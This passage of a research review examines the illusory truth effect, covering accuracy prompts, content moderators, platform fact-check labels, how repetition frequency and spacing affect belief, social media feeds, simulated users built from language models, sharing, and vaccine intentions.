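| Interest | Yes | 2.67 | 2.87 | +0.20 |
| Interest | No | 3.96 | 4.10 | +0.14 |
| Truth | Yes | 2.61 | 2.52 | −0.09 |
| Truth | No | 3.91 | 4.08 | +0.17 |

Judging a statement's truth first protected people from the effect of repetition only when they knew the fact that the statement contradicted. This fits the idea of knowledge neglect, because the question about truth seems to make people look for the right answer. It also counts against the explanation that participants remembered their first rating and repeated it. They could have done that just as well for statements about obscure facts, but repetition still raised belief in those statements.

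This raises a doubt about fake news, since few readers know a fact that directly refutes an invented story. Calvillo and Smelter tested the method in their two experiments with interest ratings, which had 575 participants in total. Some participants first rated how interesting the headlines were, and the others rated how true they were. The effects of repetition after truth ratings were *d* = 0.10 and 0.13, neither of them significant, compared with 0.33 and 0.38 after interest ratings. The difference between the groups was significant only in the second, larger experiment, where repetition raised belief in false headlines by 0.01 points after truth ratings and 0.21 after interest ratings. Readers may not need to know a specific fact if they know enough about politics to find a story unlikely.

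In that experiment, the accuracy prompt removed the advantage of repeated headlines but did not make participants more sceptical of false headlines overall. Familiarized false headlines averaged 2.28 in the interest group and 2.18 in the truth group, while novel ones averaged 2.07 and 2.17, so the two groups believed false headlines equally when both types are combined. Half of the apparent benefit comes from the truth group's higher belief in novel false headlines, a difference that may be partly due to chance.

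In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) worked with TaskUs to study moderators it employs to review posts for technology companies. Most of the moderators studied were in India and the Philippines. In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 COVID-19 headlines were, did another task, and then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones.

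The team then compared interest and accuracy ratings in three samples. The figures below show how much repetition raised accuracy ratings for false headlines. The last figure is derived from the team's estimates for moderators, and the others are as reported.

| Sample | People | After interest ratings | After accuracy ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population, India | 997 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
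| General population, Philippines | 1,184 | +0.12 | −0.05 |
| Content moderators | 239 | +0.09 | −0.06 |

The two large surveys are the best evidence that accuracy prompts work on false headlines, and they extend that evidence beyond the Western participants of most earlier studies. The result for moderators is less precise but in the same direction. It is harder to say how moderators' actual work affects what they believe, because in the experiments they first judged how interesting a headline was, whereas their job is to decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules. That decision may sometimes involve asking whether the post is true, which would already give moderators some protection against believing false posts.

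Across all materials, Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 (78 estimates) when participants judged truth in the exposure phase and 0.42 (213 estimates) when they did an unrelated task. The difference remained after adjusting for other features of the experiments.

### How long the protection lasts

Ye and colleagues write that the protection fades after about two days. But in one of the two papers they cite for this, Brashier and colleagues still found it at two days for facts that participants knew. No participants in these experiments were retested after a longer delay, and both Calvillo and Smelter, and Lin and colleagues, collected the final ratings in the same session as the first.

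Other studies suggest that the protection is incomplete after a week or more. Even when participants had judged a headline's accuracy on first seeing it, repetition still raised belief a week later in Study 3 of the 2018 paper and about two weeks later in the surveys that Lyons analysed. Neither study included a group that did a different task when first shown the headlines, so the effect might have been larger without the accuracy ratings.

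The experiments also asked participants to rate every item. A platform could hardly ask that of its users, and an occasional reminder to think about accuracy would probably protect them less.

### What platforms did

Facebook used the disputed tag for about a year. It then replaced the tag with fact-checks shown as related articles beneath suspect stories, saying that the tags had not worked well enough and might backfire. The experiments only partly support the first reason, since the tag did reduce belief somewhat, and they do not support the claim that tags backfire. Firmer wording on the label would have had better support than dropping labels for fear of a backfire.

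In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes. Users write these notes, and a note appears on a post only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. None of the experiments described here tested such notes. A note that explains why a claim is false gives readers more to remember than the word "disputed" does, but many people may see the post before the note has enough ratings to appear. Posts that never get a note could also gain credibility, as untagged headlines did in the implied truth experiments, if readers assume that other users have checked them and found nothing wrong.

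## Repetition on social media and in daily life

Pennycook and colleagues concluded in 2018 that social media platforms help belief in blatantly false stories to grow. Their experiments showed that seeing a fake headline once before raises its accuracy rating by about a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. The conclusion about platforms also assumes that users see the same false story more than once, that repetition still increases belief when exposures are numerous, days apart and mixed with other posts, and that a higher accuracy rating affects what people share or do.

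### How often people see the same false story

Most people seem to see little fabricated news. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that Americans saw an average of 1.14 fake news stories during the 2016 presidential campaign. It also cites a finding that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news during that election. If so, the average user in that 1% saw about 400 times as much as the average user outside it.

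These figures are a decade old, so they are a weak guide to today's feeds. They also count exposure to fake news in general, which can be high even if a person never sees the same story twice.

Repetition is easier to document for politicians' false claims. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, note that Donald Trump said 86 times that construction of a wall on the Mexican border had already begun. It is therefore safer to assume that people have repeatedly encountered well-known political falsehoods than the fabricated articles in the 2018 experiments.

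Exposure also varies with age. Lyons cites tracking studies in which older Americans were much more likely than younger ones to visit dubious news sites in 2016 and 2020, and shared about seven times as many links to such sites on Facebook. Yet in surveys, older people identify false stories at least as well as younger people. Lyons found that older people were more sensitive to repetition, whether or not a headline suited their politics, which could help explain the mismatch.

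But for false headlines the age difference was only a tenth of a point, which seems too small to explain a sevenfold difference in sharing. Lyons suggests that other factors, such as a stronger wish to disparage the other party, may matter more. Many exposures could widen the gap between age groups, but the surveys tested only one exposure.

### The number and spacing of repeats

Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, tested repetition by sending American participants five text messages a day for 15 days in May 2020. Each message contained a trivia statement and a question about how interesting it was. On day 16, 435 people rated the truth of ten key statements, half of them false, on a six-point scale. Counting this final survey, participants were scheduled to see two of the statements 16 times, two 8 times, two 4 times, two twice and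 two once. The statements scheduled once were therefore new on day 16.

Belief rose by about the same amount each time the number of views doubled. For false statements, the fitted model works out at approximately

rating = 3.37 + 0.25 × log₂(*n*)

where *n* is the number of views and log₂ counts the doublings. The model gives these ratings:

| Views | Estimated rating of false statements | Rise per extra view |
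|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.37 | |
| 2 | 3.62 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.87 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 4.12 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 4.37 | 0.03 |

The total rise from one view to 16 is about one point. Fazio and colleagues entered the five view counts into their model as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so their coefficient of 0.251 is the rise per doubling. They describe it instead as the rise per unit of the natural logarithm, which would make the total only 0.70.

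Repetition raised ratings of true statements as much as ratings of false ones, and true statements stayed about 0.9 points ahead. By these estimates, participants rated a false statement they had seen 16 times about as true as a true statement they were seeing for the first time (4.31). That comparison is based on only five statements of each kind. In the 2018 experiments, participants rated fake headlines they had seen once before far below real headlines they were seeing for the first time.

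Of the statements shown two, four or eight times, half appeared at even intervals across the period and half on consecutive days just before the survey. Belief did not differ reliably between the two schedules, but the consecutive views were also more recent, which may have cancelled out a benefit from wider spacing.

The total effect of repetition depends on how the views are spread across people. Suppose a feed shows a false claim 16 times. If one person sees all 16 posts, their rating rises by about one point. If eight people see it twice each, they see it a third time when they rate it, and each rating rises by about 0.40 points, for a total of about 3.2. If news follows the same curve, a story that many people see twice adds more belief overall than one that a few people see constantly.

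Hassan and Barber showed statements up to 27 times in a single online session and collected truth ratings a week later. Their two experiments had only 51 and 57 participants and used only true trivia. In the second, average ratings on a six-point scale were:

| Earlier showings | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

Hassan and Barber also call this pattern logarithmic, but it flattens faster than a logarithmic curve would. A logarithmic curve through the ratings for new statements and for those shown nine times would rise another half-point by the 27th showing. The actual rise was 0.09 and not statistically significant. Belief may level off after about nine exposures, or participants may have stopped paying attention while rating 440 statements in a session of more than an hour.

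Fazio and colleagues used a simple model of memory to examine why later repeats add less. In the model, each viewing stores a partial copy of the statement, with 60% of its features intact. When a person later judges the statement, the model compares it with every stored copy, cubes each similarity score and adds them up to get a familiarity score *I*. The truth rating is then

rating = *T* + *M* × (*I* − *B*)

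where *T* is an average rating, *M* sets how strongly familiarity counts, and *B* is a baseline that reflects how familiar the statements judged so far have been. If every viewing stores an equally good copy, each one adds about as much familiarity as the last, and belief does not level off as it did in the data. The model matched the data only when each repeat stored a poorer copy than the one before, as might happen if people pay less attention to things they have already seen. Fazio and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this is the real cause.

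Two older findings limit how far the curve applies. In a 1991 experiment by Arkes, Boehm and Xu, belief stopped rising after the second of several weekly sessions. Fazio and colleagues suggest this happened because participants rated the truth of the statements every time, which tends to weaken the effect. Koch and Zerback repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within one newspaper interview. Hassan and Barber report that repetition made the claim more believable but also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, and this suspicion reduced their belief.

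Repetition also increases belief in headlines less than belief in trivia, according to the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, and the increase after a delay can be very small. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, participants in the control conditions rated uncorrected false details from headlines again after a week or a month. Their ratings rose by only *d* = 0.08 in each of two experiments, and the rise was statistically significant in only one.

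### Different accounts and different wording

On social media, the same story often reaches people through several accounts, each with its own wording. In three experiments, Pillai and Fazio (*Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*) found no sign that this varied repetition increases belief more than one account repeating the same sentence, even though agreement among independent sources is a reason to believe something.

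Participants saw health and science headlines three times each while rating how interesting they were. They then rated the truth of these headlines and new ones on a six-point scale. The first experiment varied the wording, using headlines that different news outlets had written about the same event. The second kept the wording fixed and varied the photograph of the person who had supposedly shared the headline. The third compared one person repeating the same words with three people each using different words.

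| What varied | People | New | Repeated without variation | Repeated with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 262 | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| Person sharing | 229 | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both | 227 | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

The experiments were large enough to rule out all but a very small advantage for varied repetition, at most about 0.08 points. Participants remembered poorly who had shared what. In the third experiment, they recalled an average of 1.8 people for headlines shared by one person and 2.1 for headlines shared by three. Repetition by a single person was also enough to make a headline seem more widely accepted to them. They thought that about 60% of social media users would believe a repeated headline, whether one person or three had shared it, compared with 56% for a new one.

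One account that keeps repeating a story may therefore raise belief as much as several accounts do, and a reworded story counts as a repeat. But the people in the photographs were strangers, and all the headlines were true. Readers may keep better track of who said what when the sources are friends or news outlets they know.

The results also show that the trivia curve could greatly overestimate the effect of repetition if applied to news. The text-message model predicts a rise of 0.50 points for four views (three earlier showings plus the test). Pillai and Fazio found rises of only 0.13 to 0.20 points on the same scale, even though they tested people minutes after the exposure.

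### Feeds and simulated users

*The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects in social media* (Stump, Hartmann and Klauer, 2026) tested whether visible likes would distract people from the familiarity of a claim. The 165 participants first read plain trivia statements, then about five minutes later judged old and new statements laid out as Instagram posts. Half the participants saw like counts, either low (500 to 2,000) or high (20,000 to 80,000).

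Repetition had a very large effect. In the fitted model, a typical participant judged about 54% of new statements true and 89% of repeated ones. Showing likes did not reduce this effect, and the number of likes mattered much less than repetition. Participants who saw the counts judged an estimated 57% of new statements true when the statements had many likes and 49% when they had few. Participants were also more confident in their judgments of repeated statements, by 1.3 points on a six-point scale.

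The experiment is good evidence that repetition still affects belief when a cue of popularity is visible, but weak evidence of how large the effect is in a social media feed. Stump and colleagues chose statements so obscure that participants could not tell true from false at all, whereas most fake political headlines give readers more information to judge them by. The first exposure also did not look like social media.

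A feed can also contain many different falsehoods, which may have the opposite effect. In *From Truth-Oriented to False-Oriented Judgments* (2026), Lee, Jung and Hwang tested this with 499 people. Participants saw true and false health and science items, either evenly mixed or grouped in runs. After a run of false items, they were more likely to judge later information false, and their judgments were more accurate.

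This is consistent with the illusory truth effect, because the items in the run were different claims. Repeating one claim makes that claim more believable, but seeing many false claims can make people suspicious of whatever comes next. The two effects can interact. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* cites earlier work in which warning people that a large share of the statements had been false substantially reduced the effect of repetition. However, Lee and colleagues asked people to evaluate what they read, and someone scrolling through a feed may never do so. When most posts are true, suspicion will also lead people to reject accurate information.

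None of the experiments described here varied how often a false story appeared in people's own live feeds. A platform could test this without showing anyone extra falsehoods by removing repeats from the feeds of randomly chosen users and later asking everyone about the claims.

Some researchers instead simulate social media, using language models as the users. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether four small models respond to repetition as people do. Each model read five short feeds in which one statement kept reappearing, then rated that statement and three new ones. Gemma-3-4b-it rated repeated statements as truer, much as people do. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated them higher on every quality, including importance and interest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated them slightly truer but lower on other qualities, and GPT-5-nano showed no effect on truth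 ratings. Simulations of how a false story spreads could therefore give different results depending on the model, so simulated users cannot yet replace people in this research.

### Sharing

*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* (Vellani, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) tested whether repetition makes people more willing to share a claim. In the first of two experiments, 160 people read 30 health statements, half of them false. They then saw those statements and 30 new ones, and rated from 1 to 100 how true each was and how willing they were to share it with people in a later study. A second experiment, with 100 people, used general knowledge statements, an imaginary Twitter account and a six-point scale, and found similar results.

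| Health statements | Belief, new | Belief, repeated | Sharing, new | Sharing, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 39.6 | 44.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 |
| True | 73.8 | 77.0 | 51.9 | 53.9 |

Repetition increased willingness to share false statements by two points. The difference between new true statements and new false ones was 26 points, so what a statement said mattered far more than whether participants had seen it before.

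Vellani and colleagues conclude that repetition increases sharing because it increases belief. Once they accounted for how true each participant thought the statements were, repetition no longer had a reliable effect on sharing. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, because they did not manipulate belief separately, and people who rate the same statement twice may make their answers consistent. Repetition could also increase sharing in another way, since Effron and Raj reported in 2020 that fake headlines seem less unethical to share when people have seen them before.

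Both experiments measured stated willingness to share, and neither used political claims. Vellani and colleagues note that earlier studies of political headlines had mixed results and suggest that political motives may hide a small effect of repetition.

### Health decisions

In the third study of their 2022 paper, de Saint Laurent and colleagues tested whether repeating false claims about COVID-19 vaccines changes people's plans to get vaccinated. The study ran in June and July 2021 with 1,548 unvaccinated participants. Some saw an invented anti-vaccine headline, such as one about a Pfizer whistleblower and a suspicious fatal crash. Others saw an invented pro-vaccine headline or only neutral true ones. Within each group, some participants completed one survey and others completed two, about three days apart. Those who saw an invented headline in the first of two surveys saw it again in the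 second.

Average belief in the anti-vaccine headlines was 2.18 on a five-point scale after one exposure and 2.56 after two (*d* = 0.33). The intention to get vaccinated did not fall. Adjusted for earlier opinions of the vaccines, it averaged 4.66 on a seven-point scale after one exposure and 4.84 after two, compared with about 4.5 for people who saw only neutral headlines. Belief in the false headlines had almost no correlation with the intention to get vaccinated (*r* = −0.02).

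By mid-2021 most people had probably made up their minds about the vaccines, and their earlier opinions predicted their intentions very strongly. Even after two exposures, average belief in the story was below the midpoint of the scale, so many participants still doubted it. A story that people only partly believe may do little to change a decision they have already made.

False claims may have more influence when opinions are still forming. De Saint Laurent and colleagues cite a study of 8,001 people in which fake news reduced the intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The study took place in September 2020, before any vaccine was available to the public. But the researchers asked participants after every item whether it made them less inclined to have the vaccine, which may have encouraged them to say so. In another study, a single false headline about surveillance through a contact-tracing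 app reduced intentions to download the app by 5%. Neither result shows whether repeating a false claim increases its effect.

Longer exposure to one-sided material can change opinions much more. In *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News*, Secară and Opre had 228 people in Romania read one article a day for two weeks. Those who read only negative articles about dietary supplements came to view supplements much less favourably (*d* = 1.02), while positive articles had a smaller effect (*d* = 0.30). Each article offered new information and arguments, so most of this change may be ordinary persuasion. Social media feeds can also mix repeated claims with new arguments for the same view, so it is hard to tell how much repetition alone changes opinions.
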